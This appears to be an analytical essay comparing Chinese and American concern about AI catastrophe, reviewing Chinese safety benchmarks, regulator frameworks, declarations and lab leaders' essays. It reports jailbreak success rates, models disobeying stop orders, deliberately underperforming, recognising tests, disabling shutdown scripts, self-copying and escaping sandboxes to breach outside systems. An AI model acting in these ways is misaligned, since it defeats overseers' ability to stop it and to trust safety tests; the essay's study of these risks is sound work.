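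Most models responded safely to ordinary harmful requests until the testers used jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of harmful answers then rose from 4 to 33 percent, and the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long reasoning, rose from 12 to 45 percent. The standard DeepSeek-V3.2 reached only about 10 percent. Tong and colleagues think training a model to reason better can weaken its safety training. Jailbreaks had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, which shows that weak safeguards aren't inevitable.

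To measure catastrophic risks, the researchers described scenarios to each model, asked what it would do, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the answers. In the class that covers seizing resources and resisting shutdown, 13 of the 22 models gave unsafe answers at least a third of the time. The other nine did so less than one time in seven. The researchers stress how high the rates are, but comparing older and newer models from the same developer shows a more hopeful pattern.

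| Older and newer model | Unsafe answers on power and shutdown | Unsafe answers on self-copying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 43%, 0% | 100%, 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 97%, 10% | 93%, 30% |
| Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 | 33%, 0% | 73%, 14% |
| Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick | 70%, 53% | 90%, 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, 13% | 73%, 33% |
| Doubao 1.6, Doubao 1.8 | 93%, 93% | 97%, 100% |

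The percentages move in steps of about one-thirtieth, so each class probably has around 30 questions, and Claude's apparent decline in the middle column is a difference of one answer. Most of the improvements in the first four rows are too large to be chance. They are hard to reconcile with Concordia's finding that safety against loss of control had stagnated, though the two organisations used different tests and Concordia's report covers a later period. Doubao's results show that progress at some companies doesn't extend to all of them.

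However, these are answers to questions, not actions. A model can give a reassuring answer because its developer trained it on similar questions, and it can describe an escape it couldn't carry out. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have reported that some models can copy themselves without human help.

In another of the benchmark's tests, which comes closer to measuring behaviour, Tong and colleagues gave models long tasks with a strong incentive to finish, then told them to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disobeyed 2 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale disobeyed every time. Yet GPT-5.2 had given no unsafe answers to the questions about power and shutdown. If both results are right, asking a model about shutdown is a poor way to predict whether it will stop when told to.

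This is the most worrying result in the benchmark, and it supports Zeng's view that control depends on whether people can step in. But the test needs repeating before the result is relied on. A rate of exactly 100 percent for models from three unrelated companies may reflect something in the set-up, such as models not recognising the interruption as an order from the person in charge. Other figures in the same set of results look wrong. To measure how models behave when people can't easily check their work, the researchers used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four possible answers each. They reported "violations" of between 74 and 98 percent for all but one of the models with a score. Random guessing would give wrong answers 75 percent of the time, and models of this generation usually do far better than that. Either the researchers counted something other than wrong answers,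 or the scoring failed.

### Attack code on request

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has looked more closely at hacking, the danger that worried Wired's interviewees most. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter by George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

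The full results came out that November, and Concordia reported the main figures in AI Safety in China. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of their attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time when testers used more advanced prompting tricks, and resisted 53.7 percent of the time when testers supplied existing code and asked for a malicious rewrite.

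So a determined beginner could probably get usable attack code within a few tries. This is good evidence that the safeguards on these models were weak, but weaker evidence about the damage that would follow, because code that works on a test machine still has to get past real defences, and much simple attack code is already online. CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, so a company choosing a coding assistant couldn't tell which two to avoid.

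CAICT has done much less on loss of control. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included items on whether a model seeks power or is hostile to humanity. By early 2025, an update covered only hallucination, and all 15 models tested made things up more than 10 percent of the time (ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew the criticism after finding the coding tests. The tests he picked out from the 2026 round include the security of smartphones and coding models, but none is aimed directly at loss of control.

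### Red and yellow lines

Developers can't tell from a test score alone when to stop, so the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia, sets limits in advance to help them decide. Its "red lines" are outcomes that nobody should accept, such as a model that gives decisive help with a biological attack, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings. A companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), sets out the response for each zone. A model in the green zone can be released with standard precautions, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation, and one in the red zone calls for limits on its release or even its development.

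The laboratory published its first tests against these lines in July 2025. They covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-copying and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, but none reached the yellow line for hacking. In a later round, the laboratory found that corrupting as little as 1 to 5 percent of a model's training data could make it dishonest about unrelated subjects.

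The hacking result agreed with findings from PACEbench, a test that researchers from the laboratory and two other Chinese institutions built because they thought existing tests were too easy. It uses networks of several machines rather than isolated puzzles. Some machines have no weakness to find, and some are behind real defences. The seven models they tried could exploit a single simple flaw but did much worse on whole networks. None got past a web application firewall, which filters out malicious traffic. The researchers concluded that AI did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

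That conclusion may well have been right when they reached it. It is also consistent with the sharply rising scores on hacking puzzles that Concordia reported at about the same time, because solving puzzles is only part of breaking into a defended network. But it was soon out of date, as the Hugging Face breach showed in July 2026. At the pace of progress METR measured, a green rating from the previous summer is weak evidence of what models can do now.

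Drawing the lines takes a good deal of judgement. Tse and colleagues argue that the same ability can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on who can get the model, where they use it, and how well society can absorb the harm. This is sensible, but it means that two careful evaluators could put one model in different zones. No model reached the red zone, which is mildly reassuring about the models of 2025. It would be more reassuring if the laboratory had shown that its tests could detect a model that belonged there.

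### When a model knows it is being tested

Tse and colleagues point out that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a safety test can look safer than it is. The Beijing institute's results improved between model generations, which may be because newer models behave better or because they are better at recognising a question about shutdown and giving the answer graders want. The results fit both explanations, and both are probably partly true.

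Capability tests have the opposite weakness, because a model might do badly on purpose. Tong and colleagues tested for this by asking each model 20 questions and checking whether, under certain conditions, it gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max did so 70 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. A model that behaved this way in a hacking or biology test would get a lower capability score, which would lower its risk index when the index should rise.

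Using one AI model to grade others adds another source of error. GPT-4o graded the catastrophic-risk answers and was also one of the 22 models tested. It rated 61 percent of its own answers unsafe, so it did not obviously favour itself, but it may not be able to follow the reasoning of much more capable models.

Overall rankings are even less informative, and judging whether a model could cause a particular disaster requires looking at the test for that risk. Of 22 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers on catastrophic risks, at 12 percent, but the highest when given instructions for controlling a robot, at 69 percent. In *DeepSight* (2026), which compared 14 models on nine frontier risks, Kimi-K2-Thinking came first overall but last on manipulation.

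### Who does the testing

None of these evaluators is fully independent of the companies or the state. Concordia, which calls itself independent, wrote the open-weight framework with the developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory both develops and tests models. CAICT answers to a ministry that also promotes the industry, and it works with an industry alliance to find participants. It invites companies to register for tests that end in a certificate, so a company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away.

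Working with developers also has advantages, since they know their models best and have to fix them. The published results don't appear to favour Chinese companies. Both Concordia and the Beijing institute gave American models some of their best scores, and the institute gave its worst average score for catastrophic risks to Doubao, a Chinese model. CAICT's practice of hiding names is a more serious problem, because it protects the companies whose products most need attention.

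Political influence probably shows more in what Chinese institutions choose to test. CAICT has observed that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones tend to focus on whether models comply with domestic law, policy and values. The tests set by China's internet regulator include whether a model agrees with the Communist Party's definitions of safety, according to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*. In a joint exercise, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive categories", which they called a new kind of security risk. A Chinese model can therefore pass many safety tests without anyone checking whether it would stop when ordered to.

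Zeng's institute also helped write the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a broader assessment with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and CAICT. The assessment concluded in November that misuse was already causing harm, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remained "insufficiently understood". That conclusion seems justified given how much the tests of loss of control disagree, although the involvement of so many companies might raise suspicions that the larger danger was played down.

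## How widely are these fears shared in China?

Serious worry about an AI catastrophe seems to be a minority view in China, though some very well-placed people hold it. Knight's interviews in Wired can't show how large the minority is. More than 200 leading scholars attended the BAAI conference, and Knight could have found enough people for much the same article whether one in twenty of them feared a catastrophe or half did. A reporter who asks about danger will also find the people who think about it most, and they are probably the most likely to agree to an interview. The six well-known scientists aren't representative either, because they became prominent in this debate by speaking up. There appears to be no recent survey of ordinary Chinese AI researchers on the subject.

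Some Americans make the opposite mistake of dismissing Chinese concern about AI risk. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, told an American audience in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about AI doom, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. Logogram quotes Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst who told Congress in June 2025 that there was probably "no parallel conversation" about the risks in China. Both men were arguing against caution in the United States, and Huang has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells AI chips. Huang's claim is literally false, since Andrew Yao spoke of human elimination at Shanghai's main AI conference, but it may well be true that few people in China talk this way.

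### The public

Most people in China view AI favorably. The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 92 percent of Chinese respondents accepted or approved of AI, 68 percent were willing to trust it, and only 10 percent thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

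This survey has been cited as finding that 69 percent of people in China, and 35 percent in the United States, think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. In KPMG's summary for China, however, 69 percent is the share who think current safeguards are sufficient, so the comparison may rest on a mix-up. There is still little doubt that people in China see AI more favorably than Americans do. The polling firm Ipsos found in 2024 that 83 percent of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 percent of Americans.

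In KPMG's survey, 63 percent of Chinese respondents still said AI needs regulation, and 86 percent wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation. But 69 percent thought current safeguards were sufficient, so at least 32 percent must have held that view while also wanting regulation. Many people who want regulation probably want to keep the rules China already has, although only 49 percent of respondents knew of any.

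None of these questions was about catastrophe. Someone can expect great benefits from AI and still fear a disaster, as Zhang Ya-Qin does. The survey also predates the accidents of 2026. Some respondents may have hesitated to criticise a technology the leadership promotes, but this probably explains only part of the optimism, because many people surveyed in India are optimistic too.

A New York Times report from September 2026, summarised in ZN.ua's *Чому Китай скептично ставиться до попереджень про ризик втрати контролю над ШІ*, suggests why warnings about loss of control have so little influence in China. Many people find it almost unthinkable that the Communist Party could lose control of a technology. The party brought the internet under control, and during the pandemic it locked down cities and tracked hundreds of millions of people. If an AI system got out of control, Beijing could cut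 the power, block the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Afra Wang, a journalist in Silicon Valley, asked how anyone could convince a party with so much physical power that something inside a computer is frightening.

This confidence has some basis, since data centres need electricity and a state that can close a city can also shut down a data centre. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and two of the organisations that Claude models entered did not notice. Chinese police also can't switch off a copy of a Chinese open-weight model running in Brazil.

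One person from the Chinese AI industry told the Times that most people in it ignore the warnings. This is a single impression, but it describes the people a reporter looking for worried researchers is most likely to miss.

### Company leaders

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow frontier development and coordinate its pace. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. When a reporter asked Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, about this on 17 September, he said American developers have so much computing power that they may feel a type of risk that Chinese developers can't. Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel it too, he said, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). He also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

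Xu's premise has some independent support. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier (Stan, 2026, *'Speed up their pace'*). But that doesn't mean Chinese companies should hurry, because they can learn about the danger much more easily by reading what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their escaped agents than by reproducing the danger themselves.

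Huawei would lose business if Chinese developers slowed down, though this doesn't make Xu insincere. The company is China's main domestic supplier of equipment for training advanced AI, and Xu said the same day that it couldn't make enough to meet demand.

The premise was also becoming outdated. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round a testing sandbox, so at least one Chinese model had shown the sort of behaviour that worried the Americans. According to Thorbecke, Qian has also argued that China is closer to recursive self-improvement than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. Xu may have been describing what Chinese companies notice more than what their models can do.

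Two of the people building those models have been more open about risk. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, co-wrote a company paper that, in Thorbecke's account, bluntly warns that AI agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both discussed AGI in public and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao sees this as a growing consensus with American laboratories.

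That reading seems generous. Admitting that agents are untrustworthy is useful, especially from a company that makes them, but it is far from fearing a catastrophe. Almost any AI company would endorse "responsible deployment". In June, Tang told Musk on X that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He is therefore trying to match a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and he has defended releasing such systems as open source. American executives also warn about AI while racing to build it, so this alone doesn't prove that he is indifferent to the risks.

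Companies' actions are better evidence, because companies give something up when they take precautions. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter report that in autumn 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot curbed its Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot's change probably wasn't for show, since it weakened the company's own product, but it addresses misuse. No leading Chinese developer appears to have slowed down for fear of losing control of a model.

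### How officials play the danger down

Beijing first responded to the American warnings of September by dismissing some of them as "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

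These hostile statements show what Beijing thinks of the source of the warning, but they are fairly weak evidence about how officials see the risk itself. A government can believe that the danger is real and still reject a rival's plan to slow everyone down, since that would preserve the rival's lead.

An essay of 13 September by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is more informative about priorities. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Chen's top concern was that AI could ruin social stability through deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", followed by cyberthreats. He didn't mention human extinction. He also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to the systems that run China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping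 human control* (2026).

Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, so one would expect him to write about subversion and foreign hackers whatever he thought of runaway AI. But his essay supports part of Knight's article. The experts who spoke to Wired were worried mainly about cybersecurity, and Chen shares that worry, although he sees American models as the threat and they saw a danger to both countries.

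The clearest official ranking of loss of control comes from a November 2025 report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. CAICT sorted AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It called loss of control of AGI a "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term and depended on immature technology. CAICT said the risk still deserves long-term monitoring and technical preparation, according to AI Safety in China.

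The result depends heavily on how one combines the three factors. Suppose data leaks from chatbots are certain to cost 100 million yuan a year, and a catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of costing 1,000 trillion yuan, somewhat more than the world produces in a year. The expected cost of the catastrophe is then 10 billion yuan a year, a hundred times that of the leaks. Yet CAICT gave leaks in some industries a medium priority, above loss of control. Likelihood and maturity also overlap. The disaster is unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so the scheme in effect counts that immaturity twice.

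CAICT could fairly reply that a regulator should spend its time where it can do some good, and that nobody yet knows what rule would prevent loss of control. But the ranking appeared about eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made "unlikely in the near term" harder to defend.

### What the regulator has written about loss of control

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, takes the possibility more seriously than these statements suggest. Under its guidance, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, has published a general framework on AI risks every September since 2024. The framework indicates what officials expect future standards to cover, though it isn't binding law. Its passages on loss of control have become more concrete with each edition.

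| Edition | What is new on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, competing with humans for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend; examples of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities or broke into real systems |

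An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle added in 2025 was meant to guard against threats to human survival. TC260 issued the third edition on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI systems that learn and improve themselves, and calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology will develop beyond what people can foresee and control. The committee also wants work on internationally agreed principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. A box in the text describes models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and escaped from a test environment into outside systems to raise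 their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests can be trusted. American and British testers worry about the same kinds of behaviour.

This wording suggests that TC260 does not see loss of control as an American invention. But the concern is one among dozens, alongside biased training data, inaccurate personal information and household robots that hurt people, and TC260 still calls innovation and development the "first priority". Its list of safety risks also includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, an obvious reference to the United States. That is a very different problem from a model that resists being shut down, and its inclusion shows that TC260 uses "safety" broadly enough to cover a trade dispute.

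Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second edition acknowledged the danger of criminals building malicious models from open ones, but offered little beyond a call to strengthen assessments. More specific rules have followed for AI agents. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. China is also drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety.

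The highest-level statement came from Xi Jinping, who said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She cautions that "control" has meant several things in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal had tied human control of AI to preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati doubts that the leadership is clearly worried about what Western safety researchers call misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

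That doubt applies well to Xi's speech but less well to the framework that followed two months later, because a model that disables its own shutdown script is close to what those researchers mean. The technical officials around the regulator probably understand the problem much as their Western counterparts do, but it is less clear how far up the hierarchy that understanding reaches.

### Reading statements made under political constraint

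Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party in public, and according to Logogram, a prominent expert may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership hasn't settled on a position, experts have considerable room to say what they think.

A public warning is weaker evidence of fear when the speaker would be likely to give it without believing it. Imagine 100 senior researchers, of whom 20 fear a catastrophe. While the subject is politically uncertain, perhaps four of the worried researchers speak about it in public, along with two of the other 80 who like to sound farsighted. Two thirds of the speakers are then sincere. Now suppose the country's leader takes up the subject. Twelve of the worried researchers speak, and so do 24 of the others, because it has become safe and perhaps good for a career. There are now 36 speakers instead of six, but only a third are sincere,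 and the number of worried researchers is still 20.

These numbers are invented, but the logic suggests that warnings from before the leadership took an interest are better evidence of real worry than recent ones. It also suggests that silence proves very little, since 16 of the 94 researchers who say nothing in the first case are worried. That is 17 percent, only slightly below the 20 percent in the whole group.

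Official attitudes did change in this way. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, a large state-run event, an expert committee warned that AI could threaten human survival, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't mention its safety. Eight months later, Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his Shanghai speech to AI safety, so Chinese scientists who warned about loss of control after that were agreeing with the country's leader.

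Such warnings are also useful to Beijing. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay first published in China Daily, Dong (2025) argues that AI risk is "constructed", and that whoever defines it gains power. On this account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models puts Silicon Valley at the centre of the story, while China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong adds that this doesn't make the dangers unreal. In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that when Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are near the frontier, Lu argues, China can't credibly claim global leadership without engaging with the world's concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

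Individual researchers can have a commercial interest in these fears. Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua AI pioneer who doubts that intelligent machines can be fully obedient, is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems.

Even so, there is a strong case that the scientists who spoke early believed what they said, because there was not yet an official line on loss of control for them to follow. The regulator didn't publish an explicit loss-of-control scenario until September 2024. Huang Tiejun was already writing in 2015 about machines that surpass humans. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Zhang Bo told an audience in China that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary.

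The researchers may also influence the state. TC260 drew up its framework with research institutes and companies, so when a scientist and a regulator use the same words, the regulator may have learned them from the scientist. Some scientists also go further than the official line. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan supported a call to stop developing superintelligence, which is in tension with a policy that puts development first.

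The concern has spread a little beyond computer science. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that China's cabinet should have the legal power to suspend work on AI systems that threaten human survival. He concedes that Chinese legal scholars don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law, which suggests his proposal is far from the mainstream.

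Both explanations can be true of the same person. The leadership's interest probably explains much of the recent increase in safety talk, but some people were talking about it years earlier, probably out of conviction. Politics also limits which fears people can express. A Chinese researcher can safely say that companies are careless or that American models are dangerous. It would be much riskier to say in public that the Party might use AI to tighten its control, or hide an AI accident as the Soviet authorities tried to hide Chernobyl in 1986. Xiao writes that experts need places to disagree openly without political or regulatory consequences, which suggests that some of them are holding back.

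How the government treats powerful models should reveal more than its speeches, but so far its actions are ambiguous. ChinaTalk's writers disagreed in July about how Beijing would handle the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos. One thought Xi's speech might just be an exercise in managing foreigners, while another saw signs of real concern. A third pointed out that the government didn't seem to check new models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities, and that Kimi K3 had come out without any fuss. Three of the writers put the chance that the state would restrict a model as capable as Mythos at 80, 65 and 55 percent.

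Restrictions wouldn't show whether the fears are sincere, because a security ministry might only want to keep a good hacking tool for itself or stop foreigners from learning how it works. The mandatory standard for AI agents will be a better test. If it requires developers to prove that an agent stops when told to, and regulators hold back a popular product that fails, that will be hard to explain as diplomacy.

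## How do these concerns compare with those of US researchers?

Several of the Chinese scientists who worry most about AI have signed the same documents as worried Western researchers. These documents are a better guide to where the two groups agree than quotations picked from separate interviews, although people sign for different reasons.

### What both sides have signed

In April 2026, two months before the BAAI conference, scientists met in London for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. Their most urgent warning was that non-state groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year.

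The full text, which Tsinghua AIR published, says that AI lets less skilled people do harm and increases the harm anyone can do. The signatories had in mind attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies, power grids or air traffic control. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still keep it from becoming society-wide.

They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly and gave no date for it. In two years, AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to better than them at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, and by mid-2025 they could help non-experts with some of the steps. Helping with some steps is still far from producing a weapon, so the warning about biological misuse is less certain than the one about hacking. They mention loss of control only briefly, near the end, as one of the later dangers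 that people should see the trouble with cyberattacks as a warning of.

The signatories also drew a comparison with Chernobyl, writing that the disaster had "decimated the global nuclear industry" and that an AI catastrophe would be similarly ruinous for public trust. Stephen Casper made the remark in Wired, but Yao and Zhang had signed a statement of much the same idea two months earlier. Because the text was drafted jointly, it's unclear who thought of the comparison, but their signatures make it more plausible that some Chinese researchers share the worry.

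The only attackers the declaration mentions are "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. This probably made the text easier to agree on, because neither government had to admit that it is dangerous itself.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, goes much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The Future of Life Institute, the US non-profit that organised the statement, soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Yao, Bengio, Russell and eight Nobel laureates. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan backed the call as well.

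Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, said at the time that this only required adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers thought might well cause human extinction. He said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense. Six months later, on Capitol Hill, Zeng made nearly the same argument about the burden of proof.

The newest joint document is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026 with Casper and Mindermann among its lead writers. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on the American side, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and CAICT on the Chinese side. The contributors think AI behaviour that undermines human control is already a major practical problem for safety testing, and an early warning of loss of control. They also worry that,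 because developers now use AI to oversee other AI, the people in charge may struggle to check whether the oversight works.

This goes further on loss of control than the London declaration, and more of the industry took part. But the contributors wrote in a personal capacity, and they describe a shared research agenda as putting each party at little or no competitive disadvantage. The list of contributors includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, three of the Chinese developers closest to the frontier.

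The three documents are also less independent than they look, because they largely reflect the views of one group of scientists. Yao and Zhang signed the first two and sit on the steering committee of the third, as do Bengio and Russell. The group is influential, but its views aren't a representative sample of opinion in either country.

### What American lab leaders fear

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is probably the clearest statement of an American lab leader's fears. In this September essay, the head of Anthropic called for slower progress, a change from January, when he had described even a substantial slowdown as untenable.

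He gives two reasons for the change. The first is that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry and, left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces. The second is OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, which did little damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

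That scenario seems possible, but the essay offers little support for the specific dates. At the pace METR measured, agents would handle tasks three times as long after 6 months and ten times as long after 12, but the trend doesn't show how long a task "taking over the internet" is. Software has spread without much human help before. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, though Amodei has in mind at least twenty times as much. Defenders will also have better AI by then.

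Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with legal help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

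He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Huang Tiejun of BAAI, who did sign the 2023 call for a pause, now prefers to build stronger defences.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,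 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that six weeks is a long time in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

By that estimate, six weeks uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The lead is also too short for the plan. If safety needs an extra year or two, American companies can't get that time by giving up a lead of at most a year. Either China has to slow down as well or the lead has to grow. Amodei relies on both, since he wants to keep advanced chips out of China while negotiating with it.

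### Employees, forecasters and sceptics

Amodei took the word "pacing" from a letter that employees of American AI companies published on 28 July. It had 1,224 signatures the next day (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 a few days later, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

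According to The Decoder, the letter's signatories want to be able to slow or stop AI development if they need to, but agree on little else. The letter doesn't call for a pause. The signatories say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, a race dynamic that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled in 2013. The Chinese researcher's image of drivers speeding up in fog describes a very similar concern, although the signatories put more emphasis on AI that does AI research.

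More than a thousand people signed the American letter, which is better evidence of widespread worry inside American laboratories than a magazine interview. No comparable letter from employees of Chinese laboratories appears to exist, though signing one would be personally riskier in China. But the American letter is less of a protest against employers than it looks. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies also employ many thousands of people who did not sign.

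Some Americans think all this is far too little. Writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed, it would favor resuming as slowly as possible without losing to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful management can make superintelligence acceptably safe, and points out that Anthropic encourages others to race by competing at the frontier.

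American sceptics have been just as open. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton set out their case in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world about as electricity did, over decades, because organisations adopt new methods much more slowly than laboratories invent them. They think people can keep control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They regard a catastrophe from misaligned superintelligence as speculative. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict who can have powerful models, because they think restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure.

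The breach by OpenAI's agents in 2026 did real damage long before AI had spread through the economy, so slow adoption offers less protection than the essay suggests. But ordinary precautions would probably have prevented it, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The Singapore Consensus has since made societal resilience one of its four main areas, because its contributors concluded that preventing harm was not enough.

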